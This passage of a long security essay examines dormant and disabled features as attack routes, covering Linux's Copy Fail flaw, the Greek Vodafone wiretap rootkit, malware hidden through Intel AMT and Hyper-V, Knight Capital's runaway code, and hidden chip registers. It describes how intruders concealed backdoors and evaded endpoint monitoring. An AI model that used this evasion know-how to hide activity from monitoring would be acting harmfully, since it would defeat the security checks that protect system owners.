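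Im considers each change reasonable in isolation. The result was the kind of delayed flaw that Howard and colleagues had warned about.

The discoverers' script was 732 bytes long and worked unchanged on the four distributions they tested. Unlike many kernel attacks, it didn't depend on lucky timing. The script failed on one older kernel version, 6.1. Biggers (2026), a kernel developer, told oss-security that a change the year before had removed zero-copy support from AF_ALG in that version, apparently unintentionally.

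#### How a researcher and an AI tool found it

Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, had already studied AF_ALG as an attack surface. He noticed that zero-copy let unprivileged programs pass cached file pages into the kernel's encryption code and suspected that nobody had examined the consequences closely. He then used Xint Code, an AI tool that searches source code for vulnerabilities, to check all the encryption code.

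The tool's prompt was to examine everything that ordinary programs could reach, and it included the fact that cached pages of read-only files could arrive as input. The scan took about an hour and ranked Copy Fail as the most serious flaw it found. It also found other severe flaws, including another way to gain root.

This account comes from the people behind the tool, who have an interest in its reputation, but they credit Lee with the starting idea. The prompt already specified where to look and what was odd about the input. The tool followed that idea through a large body of code, including an algorithm that almost nobody would have had reason to call through AF_ALG. Little-used code has often escaped attention because reading it is tedious, and a tool that reads it in an hour removes some of that protection.

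#### Evidence of exploitation

The researchers reported the flaw to the kernel's security team on March 23, 2026. Developers committed a fix on April 1, and the researchers published the flaw and a working script on April 29. On their website, copy.fail, they describe the month's delay as time for distributions to prepare patches. But when they published, several older kernel versions that still received long-term support had no fix, and Biggers posted adapted patches for five of them the next day. He later wrote that the patching had gone "very badly".

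The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added Copy Fail to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on May 1, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability Affecting Linux* (2026). CISA cited evidence of active exploitation (The Hacker News, 2026). Microsoft (2026) described exploitation at that point as limited and mostly consisting of tests with the published script, but expected more attacks within days. Attackers probably used Copy Fail, but these reports don't show that they used it widely.

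An attacker must also be able to run a program on the machine to use Copy Fail, so the flaw is less urgent on a personal laptop than on a server that runs code for many customers. Such servers often separate customers with *containers*, isolated environments that share one kernel and its page cache. A program in one container could therefore use the flaw to attack the whole server.

According to the copy.fail website, tools that compare files with their known checksums normally read those files through the page cache, so they would probably detect the change while it lasted but find nothing after a restart. This is more accurate than Im's claim that such tools would not notice the change because the file on disk stays the same.

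### The dispute over AF_ALG

The day after the disclosure, Biggers called AF_ALG a "massive, largely pointless attack surface" and said he hoped Copy Fail would help get it removed. He argued that programs can encrypt data without the kernel, because encryption is only arithmetic. The kernel needs encryption code for its own functions, but Biggers pointed out that IPsec and WireGuard, another protocol for encrypting network traffic, keep working with AF_ALG disabled.

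AF_ALG's record of vulnerabilities supports Biggers. The kernel documentation gives 17 examples, with identifiers from 2011 to 2026. Biggers says AI models have sped up the discoveries, and AI-generated reports have also led kernel developers to remove old drivers. But 11 of the 17 identifiers date from 2019 or earlier, so AF_ALG was a regular source of flaws well before AI tools could find them.

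AF_ALG is hard to remove mainly because a few programs depend on it. They include iwd, which connects computers to wireless networks, bluez, which handles Bluetooth, and cryptsetup, which encrypts disks and needs AF_ALG only with certain options. Linux has a firm rule against kernel changes that break existing programs. Biggers said that developers had not even managed to remove MD4, a long-obsolete algorithm, because iwd still used it. He complained that the developers of these programs see a convenient interface while other people spend their time repairing it.

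To support iwd, a distribution has to leave AF_ALG available to all its users, as with the feature that 1% of owners use. But most people who rely on AF_ALG probably don't know it, since they chose a wireless program, not an encryption interface.

People discovered some uses of AF_ALG only when they tried to do without it. Jon Kohler replied to Biggers's proposal to deprecate the interface by reporting that computers using software from Enterprise Linux 9, a family that includes Red Hat's distribution, stopped during startup when he disabled AF_ALG completely. They were running in a mode that follows FIPS, the US government's encryption standards, and used AF_ALG to check that nobody had altered the kernel. Biggers answered that the checking program could easily include its own copy of the algorithm. Jeff Barnes objected that the obvious alternative, a general encryption library, would add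 to the code that needs certification.

Others defended part of what AF_ALG was meant to do. Obenour (2026), who wanted the interface removed, thought the only reason to keep it was to support small devices with weak processors and useful accelerators, which she considered rare. Lutomirski (2026) said it "would not be completely crazy" for the kernel to offer a simple function that computes a result with a secret key. A program using it would not need to keep the key in its own memory, where a bug could leak it. Biggers had answered a similar argument by saying that a separate ordinary program could guard the key equally well.

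These objections are reasons to be careful about removing the interface, but not to keep it as broad as it originally was. Lutomirski's function would do one job, and the startup check needs one algorithm. Biggers said there was "zero reason" to give ordinary programs access to authencesn, and none of these uses requires it.

### What the developers changed

The immediate fix reversed the 2017 optimization, so the kernel again kept input and output separate. The developers found that the optimization had brought no benefit. Owners who could not update immediately could block the module from loading, but as champtar (2026) noted on LWN, this works only if the distribution supplies the code as a module. If the code is built into the kernel, the owner needs a different setting at startup.

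The developers then reduced what AF_ALG would do on request. They deprecated it, which warns programmers not to rely on it but does not prevent its use. Biggers also proposed removing zero-copy, and confirmed that this alone would have stopped the Copy Fail script. Programs can still make the same requests, but the kernel now copies the data first, which is slower in some cases. According to the kernel documentation, zero-copy and accelerator support are gone, so AF_ALG no longer serves its original purpose.

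The loss of accelerator support affected at least one legitimate user, who reported to the kernel developers that a hardware-key tool had stopped working. The tool relied on a key that only the hardware could use, and the user knew of no other interface for it.

In June 2026, Biggers proposed a list of permitted algorithms, based on what known programs use. It allowed any program to use five algorithms and reserved another 20 for programs with certain administrative privileges, which iwd already has. The list left out authencesn. If a program requests an algorithm it isn't allowed to use, the kernel returns an error that the algorithm does not exist. Biggers chose this error over "permission denied" because it is more likely to make the program switch to its own encryption code.

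Torvalds (2026), who created Linux and leads its development, suggested going further and requiring administrative privileges for every use of AF_ALG if possible, but the developers did not do so. In July, Xu (2026), who maintains the kernel's encryption code, accepted three more algorithms because some people still used them with cryptsetup.

The list is now part of the kernel. The Linux kernel documentation's */proc/sys/crypto/* (2026) describes a setting that takes effect from version 7.3 and has three values. The default, 1, permits only the listed algorithms. An administrator can choose 0 to restore unrestricted access or 2 to disable AF_ALG completely. A default installation therefore still accepts some AF_ALG requests from unprivileged programs, but refuses the one that Copy Fail needed.

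Distributions can act before the kernel's default changes. Fedora planned to restrict AF_ALG to its known users, partly to find out who else depended on it before it disappeared. An August 2026 comment in Red Hat Bugzilla's *Disable in Kernel Crypto Userspace API (Phase 1)* described the work as almost finished.

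## Disabled features that someone switches on

Before an attacker can use a disabled feature, somebody has to remove or get around whatever blocks it, such as a setting or a missing licence. The attackers behind Code Red only had to send input.

Manufacturers often disable features so that they can ship the same software to every customer and charge extra for some functions. The block only has to stop customers from using functions they haven't paid for, so it may do little against an intruder who can change the software. One example is a disabled wiretapping function in the Greek mobile phone network.

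### The Greek wiretapping case

In 2004 and 2005, intruders tapped the mobile phones of about 100 people in Greece. The targets included Prime Minister Costas Karamanlis and his wife; the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice; the mayor of Athens; peace activists; and an employee of the US embassy. All were customers of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs the technical side from testimony to the Greek parliament, technical documents and interviews.

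#### How a legal wiretap works

A phone network connects calls through *exchanges*, which are large special-purpose computers. Vodafone Greece used the AXE exchange made by the Swedish company Ericsson. When the police have a warrant to tap a phone, they take it to the phone company, and the exchange does the tapping. On an AXE exchange, two pieces of software share the work:

- The *remote-control equipment subsystem* (RES) runs inside the exchange. During a call on a tapped phone, it copies the conversation and sends the copy to a phone line that the police use.
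- The *interception management system* (IMS) is the program in which the phone company's staff set up a tap, by filling in a form.

The IMS lists the taps that staff have requested, and the RES lists the taps that are running. If the IMS lists three taps and the RES lists four, one tap is probably illegal. Staff can run an audit to check for such differences.

Ericsson sold the IMS as an option, and Vodafone had not bought it. In early 2003, Vodafone's technicians upgraded the exchanges to a new release of the AXE software that included the RES. From then on, the exchanges contained the code for copying calls, but Vodafone's staff had no program for activating it.

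#### What the intruders changed

Exchanges often run for decades without a break, because a restart would cut off calls, including calls to emergency services. Ericsson therefore designed the AXE exchange to let technicians change its software while it is running. The release that Vodafone used consisted of about 1,760 blocks of code, each with some spare memory. To change a block, a technician puts new instructions in the spare memory and replaces one of the original instructions with a jump to the new ones.

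The intruders used this method to install their own software on three exchanges between August 4 and 10, 2004, just before the Olympic Games opened in Athens. The intruders patched 29 blocks, according to Ericsson officials. The patches did the job of the missing IMS by starting taps directly through the RES. Each exchange then sent a copy of each tapped call to one of the "shadow" phones, along with text messages about the call and the location of the tapped phone. There were 14 shadow phones, all prepaid and therefore hard to trace, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that the security specialist Bruce Schneier quoted in 2006 (Schneier, in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal*).

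The intruders also hid their changes. They kept the tapped numbers in a part of memory that the rest of the exchange had no record of, and they changed the command that lists active blocks so that it left out the ones related to wiretapping. Technicians normally verify the existing code before an upgrade by comparing checksums. Since nobody noticed the patches, Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that the intruders had altered the checksum command too.

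The intruders built in a backdoor for later access. If someone typed a harmless command followed by six spaces, the exchange turned off its transaction log, along with the alarm that should have reported this, and accepted wiretapping commands. A *rootkit* is software that alters an operating system and hides the changes. As far as Prevelakis and Spinellis knew, this was the first one found on a telephone exchange or any other special-purpose system.

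#### Why the half-installed state helped

The upgrade had given the exchanges the ability to tap calls but not the IMS, so Vodafone had no list of requests to compare with the taps and could not run the audit. It also had little reason to look for illegal taps, since it did not offer legal ones.

A complete installation would have recorded every tapped number in an official list inside the exchange, so the intruders would have had to suppress that record as well. They might have managed this and stayed hidden, since they could falsify the list of active blocks. The IMS itself could also have been a target. In February 2006, before the details of the attack were public, Spinellis complained in *A Malfeasant Design for Lawful Interception* that the IMS was designed without separation between its parts and with too little attention to security.

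Still, having the RES without the IMS was worse for Vodafone than having both or neither. The IMS would have given Vodafone some chance of noticing the taps, and without the RES the intruders would have had to write the code for copying calls themselves.

#### Discovery and lost evidence

The intruders gave themselves away on January 24, 2005, when they updated their software and the update interfered with text message forwarding. The exchange automatically reported the failures, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate what looked like an ordinary fault.

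Ericsson's investigators examined the *dumps*, copies that an exchange regularly makes of all its programs and data. They found two areas of memory that contained the tapped numbers, and then the code that used them. The code existed only in executable form, so the investigators had to reconstruct the original program, which came to about 6,500 lines. Older dumps showed when the taps had been active and who had called whom, but not what anyone had said.

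Ericsson told Vodafone about the software on March 4, and four days later Giorgos Koronias, the head of Vodafone Greece, ordered its removal. He said the company had to react immediately. But the removal almost certainly warned the intruders, who could switch off the shadow phones before the police could locate them. Costas Tsalikidis, who ran network planning at Vodafone Greece, died on March 9 in an apparent suicide, which his family disputed. Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote in 2007 that nobody had found a connection between his death and the taps.

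Other evidence disappeared during the investigation. In July 2005, Vodafone upgraded two of the three servers that staff used to access the exchanges' management system. The upgrade erased the access logs, and Vodafone had no backups. Vodafone also destroyed the visitors' books for the period when the intruders updated their software, as it routinely did after six months. It kept the exchanges' transaction logs for only five days because it needed the storage space for billing data.

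In 2007, nobody could say who was responsible. Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant in 2015 for an alleged operative of the US National Security Agency.

Greece's communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006. It accused the company of obstructing the investigation by not disclosing the surveillance system, according to The Register's *Vodafone fined 76m over Greek wiretap scandal* (2006). Vodafone called the penalty illegal and unfair and planned to contest it before the Council of State, a high court, according to *Wiretapping scandal in Greece ends with record fine* by the digital rights group EDRi.

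#### Whether Vodafone knew about the code

Vodafone and Ericsson contradicted each other about what Vodafone had known. In the report that Schneier quoted, Vodafone claimed not to have known that its equipment contained even the basic parts of the interception software. It said Ericsson had neither informed Vodafone's top managers in Greece nor given Vodafone's technical division a special briefing. Bill Zikou, who ran Ericsson's Greek business, told parliament that Ericsson had informed Vodafone through its sales staff and manuals.

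The documents support Ericsson's claim that it supplied the information. Prevelakis and Spinellis cite a letter that Ericsson sent with the 2003 upgrade, stating that the RES was included. The letter does not disprove Vodafone's claim about its managers, because it may have been read only by the technicians who installed the upgrade, and they may have had no reason to ask what an intruder could do with the RES. The RES was therefore documented, but the people responsible for security at Vodafone may not have known that it was there.

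Vodafone ordered the missing interception software from Ericsson in October 2005, more than seven months after the discovery of the taps.

### Features that intruders enabled after breaking in

The Greek intruders had to write a replacement for a missing program. Other features can be switched on just by changing settings, once an intruder controls the machine. Two groups of hackers did or may have done this to hide from security software.

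#### PLATINUM and Intel's management channel

PLATINUM is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers who mainly targeted governments, defence contractors and telecommunications companies in South and Southeast Asia. Axios' *Notorious Platinum hacker group resurfaces* (2019) described the group as probably state-sponsored and noted that some of its malware had gone undetected for at least seven years.

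Microsoft reported in June 2017 that the group had found a new use for Active Management Technology (AMT), a feature of many Intel chips for business computers. AMT lets a company's technicians repair a computer remotely, even if it won't start. It runs on a small separate processor in the chipset, which has its own operating system and access to the network hardware, and can work while the main processor is off.

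AMT's *Serial-over-LAN* feature carries text between a technician and the computer. The data passes through the separate processor and bypasses Windows's networking software, so a firewall running on Windows cannot block it and monitoring programs on the same computer cannot detect it. The channel works even if the user has disabled networking in Windows, as long as the computer is physically connected to a network.

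PLATINUM used the channel to move files, including malware, between computers inside networks it had already broken into. It needed two things first:

- It needed administrator privileges on the target computer.
- It needed the username and password for AMT, which somebody chooses when setting the feature up.

Serial-over-LAN is off by default. Microsoft did not know whether the PLATINUM group had switched it on or had found the victim already using it and stolen the password. If AMT was not yet set up, an administrator could set it up from within Windows and choose any username and password.

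The attack did not exploit a flaw in AMT. Microsoft had seen the tool on only a few computers, but believed it was the first malware to communicate through this channel. It also said that its security product could detect the misuse by analysing behaviour on the computer. The channel hid the traffic from programs on the victim's computer, but other equipment on the network could still have observed it.

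#### Curly COMrades and the hidden virtual machine

A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one, with its own operating system and files. Some editions of Windows include Hyper-V, a component that can run virtual machines once the owner enables it. Developers and administrators use it to test software, but most office workers don't need it.

*Curly COMrades* (Vrabie, Schipor and Zugec, 2025), a report for the security company Bitdefender, describes how a group that supports Russian interests used Hyper-V to hide on victims' computers. The group could already run commands remotely on those computers. It must also have had administrator privileges, since Windows requires them to enable Hyper-V.

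In early July, the group enabled Hyper-V on two computers and disabled its management tools. A few days later, it downloaded a ready-made virtual machine in an archive disguised as a video file, then started the machine. The virtual machine ran a small version of Linux and used only 120 megabytes of disk space and 256 megabytes of memory. The group named it "WSL", after a different Windows feature that developers use to run Linux and that rarely arouses suspicion.

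The virtual machine contained two programs the group had written. One let the group send commands to the virtual machine, and the other passed its network traffic through a hidden connection. Companies commonly use *endpoint detection* software, which watches the files and programs on each computer for signs of an attack. Because the group's programs ran in a separate operating system inside the virtual machine, many of these products could not examine them.

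The traffic was easier to detect than PLATINUM's because it had to leave through Windows' networking software, where a program inspecting network traffic on the real computer could still see it. To an outside observer, however, it appeared to come from the victim's computer rather than a separate machine.

Disabling the management tools left these computers in a state similar to that of Vodafone's exchanges, where the function worked but the program that normally controls it was missing. The Curly COMrades group created this state deliberately, while at Vodafone it resulted from a purchasing decision.

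### Could the intruders have used their own tools?

One objection to treating these cases as evidence against dormant features is that anyone who can patch a telephone exchange or enable a Windows component already has extensive control of the machine. Such an intruder could install their own tool, so removing the dormant feature would not have protected the victim.

The objection is correct that the intruders did not get in through the feature. But it holds only if a tool of their own would have served them equally well, which depends on what the feature contributed in each case.

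| Case | Access needed first | What the dormant feature supplied | What the intruders brought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek wiretaps | The ability to change the software of a running exchange | Code that copied calls and sent them to another line | Patches that started and hid the taps, and the shadow phones |
| PLATINUM | Administrator privileges and an AMT password | A network channel outside Windows | A file-transfer tool |
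| Curly COMrades | The ability to run commands remotely as an administrator | Software for running a virtual machine | A small Linux system and two programs |

PLATINUM is the best answer to the objection, because the group had already used a tool of its own. According to Microsoft, an earlier version of the file-transfer tool communicated through the normal networking functions of Windows. The new version used almost the same message format, with some added data for detecting transmission errors. The main change was the channel, which the group rewrote a working tool to use. A program installed in Windows could not have provided the same channel, because its traffic would have passed through Windows networking software, where a firewall could block it.

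The intruders in Greece probably had the skill to write their own code for copying calls, but the RES already worked with the rest of the exchange, and Ericsson had tested it. The only part of the operation known to have failed was the intruders' own software, and that failure exposed them. Writing the call-copying code as well would have given them more chances to make a mistake that somebody noticed.

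A vendor's function also attracts less suspicion than a new program. Security specialists call the use of a system's own tools *living off the land*. *ProblemChild* (2020), a paper on detecting such attacks, points out that intruders who use programs already installed on Windows put fewer new files on the disk, which makes detection less likely. *Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and Koch, 2025), a paper mainly about the misuse of language models, adds that companies usually have these tools on their lists of permitted programs. The tools also don't match any *signature*, a pattern that security software uses to recognize known malware.

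This advantage is smaller if the feature is initially disabled. An administrator may ignore a tool that runs every day, but a component that suddenly starts on an accountant's computer is unusual. The company can benefit only if it checks for such changes, and it may have no procedure for monitoring a feature it doesn't use.

The objection is strongest for Curly COMrades. Some intruders bring their own software for running virtual machines. The security company Sophos lists cases going back to 2020 in which attackers used QEMU, a free program of this kind (Sophos' *QEMU abused to evade detection and enable ransomware delivery*). If Hyper-V had been missing from the victims' computers, Curly COMrades could probably have used QEMU. Installing another program might have attracted attention, but the malware would have been hidden in much the same way. The group also had alternatives, as Vrabie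 and colleagues found at least five other tools with which it had tried to maintain hidden connections.

The objection also assumes that switching a feature on requires as much access as installing a tool, which is not always true. On May 1, 2017, Intel disclosed a flaw in AMT and two related products. Tom's Hardware's *Intel AMT Vulnerability Shows Intel’s Management Engine Can Be Dangerous* explains that on computers where these management features were not yet set up, the flaw let a local user without special privileges set them up and gain control of the system. PLATINUM did not need this flaw, but an intruder who could not install software as an administrator could use it to gain that ability through the disabled feature. *UPDATE Critical Privileges Escalation Vulnerability in Intel AMT Service* (2017), an advisory from CERT-EU, the EU institutions' computer emergency team, lists versions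 from 6 to 11.6 as affected, though Intel said that consumer PCs were not.

The objection therefore holds if the intruder already has full control and can bring an equally good substitute, but not if the feature does something that added software cannot, as with AMT's separate network channel, or can be switched on with fewer privileges than a new tool would need.

### Knight Capital

A disabled feature can also start by accident. Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, it lost more than $460 million because its computers ran a function it had stopped using nine years earlier. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

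#### The old code

Knight used a program called SMARS to send orders to stock exchanges. SMARS received a "parent" order from another part of Knight's system and divided it into smaller "child" orders, depending on how many shares were available. For example, it might fill a parent order for 1,000 shares with ten child orders for 100 shares each.

Power Peg, one function of SMARS, used a counter to keep a running total of the shares traded. It stopped sending child orders when the total reached the size of the parent order. In the example, it would stop after the tenth trade.

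Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. The change broke Power Peg so that, if started, it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete. Nothing started it for the next seven years.

Power Peg ran only if an order carried a particular *flag*, a marker that can be set to "yes" or "no". In 2012, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, which was due to start on August 1. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and Knight's programmers reused the old flag to activate it. The flag now had two meanings, depending on which code a server contained:

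| Code on the server | What an order with the flag set to "yes" started |
|---|---|
| New code | The new programme for small investors |
| Old code | Power Peg, without a working counter |

This was safe only if Knight replaced the old code on every server. SMARS ran on eight servers, and Knight began installing the new code in stages on July 27. A technician missed one server, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check the installation.

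#### The 45 minutes

The first warning was a set of 97 automatic emails that one of Knight's systems sent to staff before the stock market opened on August 1, starting at about 8:01 a.m. The emails mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff did not usually read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth received orders with the reused flag and started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer had a counter. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

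Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, a sensible reaction to a problem that appears just after an update. This made things worse because those servers still contained Power Peg, and orders with the flag now started it there too.

The trading lasted about 45 minutes. In that time, SMARS turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades, or almost 19,000 trades for each order:

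4,000,000 ÷ 212 ≈ 18,900

The trades involved more than 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned in the other 74. It lost over $460 million on these positions. The trades also moved prices for other investors. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of trading during the period, and the price changed by more than 10%.

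#### What would have prevented it

The SEC identified several points at which Knight could have prevented the loss. A test in 2005 could have revealed that moving the counter had broken Power Peg, a second check in July 2012 could have found the missed server, and staff could have investigated the emails before the market opened. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the trading.

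The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the first it had brought under its rule on controls for brokers with direct access to the markets.

Nobody attacked Knight. Customers' ordinary orders were enough to start Power Peg, and no one outside the company had to know that it existed. Knight thought the old code was gone, but its programmers had made it reachable by reusing the flag. The flag had been Knight's only protection against accidental activation, because the company had no safeguard of the kind that DO-178C requires in aircraft software.

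## Test, debug and undocumented functions in hardware

A chip's functions are circuits in the silicon, so its owner cannot delete an unused one the way Knight Capital could have deleted Power Peg after it stopped using it. A software update can still change who may use the circuit.

Some circuits in a chip are meant for the manufacturer rather than the owner. A processor may contain billions of transistors, too small and numerous for an engineer to probe one by one, so designers add ways to inspect the chip's internal state. The most common is JTAG, an interface that connects a chip's internal *registers* (small stores that hold data or settings) in a chain. An engineer can halt the chip, move the contents of the chain out through a few pins one bit at a time, and move new values in. According to *CWE-1191*, MITRE's catalogue entry on poorly protected debug access, nearly every product includes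 JTAG because it helps with design, testing and production.

Designers also add hidden switches called *chicken bits*, which turn off part of a chip. If a new processor produces errors, an engineer can switch off one unit after another until the errors stop. MITRE's *CWE-1242*, which covers chicken bits and undocumented features, notes that they help engineers quickly isolate faulty components and features that slow the chip down. Some of these switches turn off security functions.

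### How manufacturers lock test functions

A debug port gives access to almost everything in a chip, so manufacturers usually try to lock the port before sale. They have four main methods.

- **Blowing a fuse.** This disables the port permanently, for the manufacturer as well as for attackers.
- **Requiring a password or key.** The manufacturer can still use the port, but the lock depends on the circuit that checks the key.
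- **Hiding the pins.** Some designers bury the connections between the layers of the circuit board. An attacker can still reach them by wiring into the board.
- **Keeping quiet.** The manufacturer leaves the registers out of the public documentation. MITRE warns that this is not sufficient protection.

MITRE illustrates the second method with a chip design from a 2021 hacking contest. The design was supposed to check a 512-bit secret, but a mistake made it use only 32 bits and fill the rest with zeros. That left 2³² possible secrets, or about 4.3 billion. An attacker who could try a million a second would need at most 72 minutes:

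4,294,967,296 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 4,295 seconds

Another fault in the same design put no limit on wrong guesses.

The lock also has to work from the moment the chip starts. MITRE lists a real product that left its JTAG port open while the chip ran its built-in startup code, which gave attackers a brief chance to extract encryption keys. In another example, an attacker halts a home router before its operating system loads, then copies all its software without reaching the login prompt. MITRE's *2025 Most Important Hardware Weaknesses* (2025) includes poorly protected debug ports and debug modes that override a chip's other locks.

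### Operation Triangulation

Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), of the Russian security company Kaspersky, described an attack on iPhones that depended on hardware registers that no known software used. The victims included Kaspersky's own researchers. The Record, a news site, reported that the campaign, which Kaspersky named Operation Triangulation, had been active since 2019. The Russian government blamed the United States and alleged that Apple had helped, which Apple denied. Kaspersky has not attributed the attack to anyone.

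Like FORCEDENTRY, this was a zero-click attack that began with an iMessage attachment. It then went through four main steps:

1. The attachment, a PDF, exploited a flaw in an undocumented font instruction that existed only in Apple's software and dated from the early 1990s.
2. The attackers used a debugging feature of Apple's JavaScript software to change its memory and call other functions on the phone.
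3. A counting error in the kernel let them read and write the phone's physical memory.
4. The unknown hardware registers let them change the part of memory that the phone still protected.

The fourth step was necessary because recent iPhones have a hardware-based defence called the Page Protection Layer. It guards, among other things, the *page tables*, which determine what memory each program may use. Normally, even an attacker who can write to the kernel's memory can't change these tables.

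Software controls many parts of a chip by writing to addresses that lead to registers instead of ordinary memory. The attackers loaded such registers with data, the data's destination address, and a short code calculated from the data. The hardware then wrote the data to that address, 64 bytes at a time, bypassing the protection. As with the Intel management channel that PLATINUM used, the hardware did something that the attackers' software could not do.

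#### What Kaspersky established

Apple's firmware, the software built into its devices, contains a list of the addresses that belong to each part of the chip. Most of the registers used in the attack were not on the list. Larin searched other devices' lists, Apple's published source code, the kernel and the startup software, and found no reference to them. He also found the feature in the M1 chip used in Macs, but macOS never accessed that address range while he was recording activity there.

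Three findings indicated that the registers belonged to the coprocessor that manages the graphics unit. Their addresses lay between or close to the coprocessor's known addresses, the attack began by adjusting the graphics unit's power control, and the coprocessor crashed when Larin tried to access the registers. He identified one group as debug registers, partly because it accepted a standard unlocking code. He could not identify the group that performed the protected writes.

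#### What remained a guess

Larin and colleagues first guessed that Apple's engineers or the factory used the feature for debugging or testing, or that Apple had included it by mistake. They thought the short code was a secret hash that served as a simple lock.

In January 2024, they corrected this after the hardware specialist Hector Martin recognized the code as a *Hamming code*, which memory hardware uses to detect and repair errors. The attack calculated 10 check bits for every 256 bits of data, the usual number for that much data. Nine check bits are enough to locate one wrong bit, because they can distinguish 512 cases and the hardware needs only 266: an error in any of the 256 data bits, an error in any of the 9 check bits, or no error. A tenth bit lets the hardware detect when two bits are wrong.

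Larin and colleagues concluded that the feature gives direct access to the *cache*, a small, fast memory that holds copies of data in use. The correction also weakens the case for a deliberate backdoor, because anyone writing directly to this kind of memory has to supply the error-correcting code. A secret hash would suggest that somebody had deliberately restricted access and told the attackers how to get in.

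Nobody has explained publicly how the attackers learned to use the registers. Larin and colleagues think they may have learned by experimenting, but they would have had to work out where each register was, what it did and the order in which to use them. Apple may instead have revealed the information by accident. Larin had previously exploited forgotten registers in PlayStation disc drives, which he understood because Sony's older firmware had used them. He doubts that Apple's released firmware ever used the registers in this attack.

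#### The repair

Apple fixed CVE-2023-38606 in July 2023 by adding the registers' addresses to a list that the kernel checks before it lets software reach certain addresses. The registers are still in every affected phone, so the protection depends on the kernel enforcing the list.

To get past the Page Protection Layer, the attackers had to find and master an extra hardware feature, which Apple could block without replacing any phones. Larin and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that advanced hardware protections are useless against a sophisticated attacker if other hardware can bypass them.

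### The hidden mode in VIA's C3 processors

The Triangulation attackers may have had inside information, but Christopher Domas found a hidden mode in the C3, a processor from the Taiwanese company VIA, without any. He described the discovery in *GOD MODE unlocked* (Domas, 2018), a talk at the Black Hat security conference. Manufacturers put the C3 in cash machines, shop tills, medical equipment and some PCs.

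The C3 is an x86 processor, so it separates privileges into "rings", with the kernel running in ring 0 and ordinary programs in ring 3. Domas started with patents. According to one, manufacturers left some control registers undocumented because access could let users bypass security mechanisms or reveal proprietary information. Other patents described a second kind of instruction that a control register could enable.

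Domas then searched for the right switch:

1. He tried to read every possible control register and found that about 1,300 existed.
2. He measured how long the processor took to read each one. Registers with similar functions take similar times, so he could set aside large groups of near-duplicates. This left 43 registers of 64 bits each, or 2,752 possible switches.
3. He had a second computer flip the switches one at a time and cut the power whenever the test machine crashed. After about a week and hundreds of restarts, he knew which ones he could turn on safely.
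4. He turned on all the safe switches and scanned the processor for new instructions. He found exactly one, and then the single bit that enabled it.

The new instruction gave access to a different instruction set, which Domas attributed to a small second core inside the processor. He had no manual for this instruction set, so he ran random instructions on seven machines for three weeks and compared each machine's state before and after. Some instructions read and changed the kernel's memory even when an ordinary program issued them, so a program could use them to give itself root privileges.

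How serious this was depended on whether the bit that enabled the mode was set by default. Only code in ring 0 could set it, and such code already controlled the machine. But *project:rosenbridge*, Domas's published collection of tools and notes, reports that some systems had the mode enabled by default, which let any program use it. The tools let owners check the bit and turn it off.

Domas called the mode a backdoor. One reply is that VIA had documented it for embedded use, by companies that build the processor into other equipment, though Domas said he had been unable to find a developer manual. If VIA did document it, the mode was not secret from everyone, which counts against calling it a backdoor. But the documentation would not have made the machines safer, because a program could use the mode either way and a shopkeeper with a C3 in the till would be unlikely to read documentation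 for equipment makers.

### The ESP32 dispute

The ESP32 is a cheap Wi-Fi and Bluetooth chip made by the Chinese company Espressif. More than a billion are in use, according to the electronics news site CNX Software. In March 2025, the Spanish security company Tarlogic announced it had "detected a backdoor" in the chip, as quoted in All3DP's *Espressif Denies ESP32 Backdoor, Will Remove ‘Debug Commands’ Anyway*. After others objected, Tarlogic changed the term to "hidden feature".

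Bluetooth devices have a *host*, software that handles tasks such as pairing, and a *controller*, which operates the radio. The host sends commands to the controller. The Bluetooth standard defines most of these commands, but manufacturers can add their own. Tarlogic's *ESP32 hidden HCI vendor commands, technical details and use cases* lists 29 undocumented commands for Espressif's ESP32 chip, two of which are not implemented. Some of the others can read and write the chip's memory, change its Bluetooth address or send unusual radio packets. Tarlogic found the commands by analysing files that Espressif had published for developers.

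#### Who could use the commands

*ESP32 Undocumented Bluetooth Commands* (Jain, 2025) gives Espressif's technical reply. In most products, the host and the controller run on the same ESP32 as parts of one program, so code that can send the commands already has full control of the chip. Less commonly, another computer acts as the host and sends commands to the ESP32 over a cable or circuit-board connection.

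| Attacker's starting point | Can they send the commands? | What they gain |
|---|---|---|
| Within radio range or on the internet | Not without another flaw | Nothing from the commands alone |
| Running code on an ESP32 that works alone | Yes | Almost nothing, since the code already controls the chip |
| Controlling a separate host computer | Yes | Control of the ESP32 |
| Holding a device that has a separate host, with access to the connection | Yes | Control of the ESP32 |

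Jain argued that the commands add no attack surface, because an attacker has to break in some other way first. This is convincing for an ESP32 that works alone but not for one with a separate host. Tarlogic points out that a program on the host may be allowed to send Bluetooth commands without being allowed to read the stored pairing keys. Such a program could use the undocumented commands to read a key from the ESP32's memory during a connection. It could also change the ESP32's software so that the chip accepted later instructions by radio, which would let an attacker keep control of the chip after the owner removed the malware from the host. The change could survive a restart, though the newer version of Espressif's protection against unauthorized software makes this much harder.

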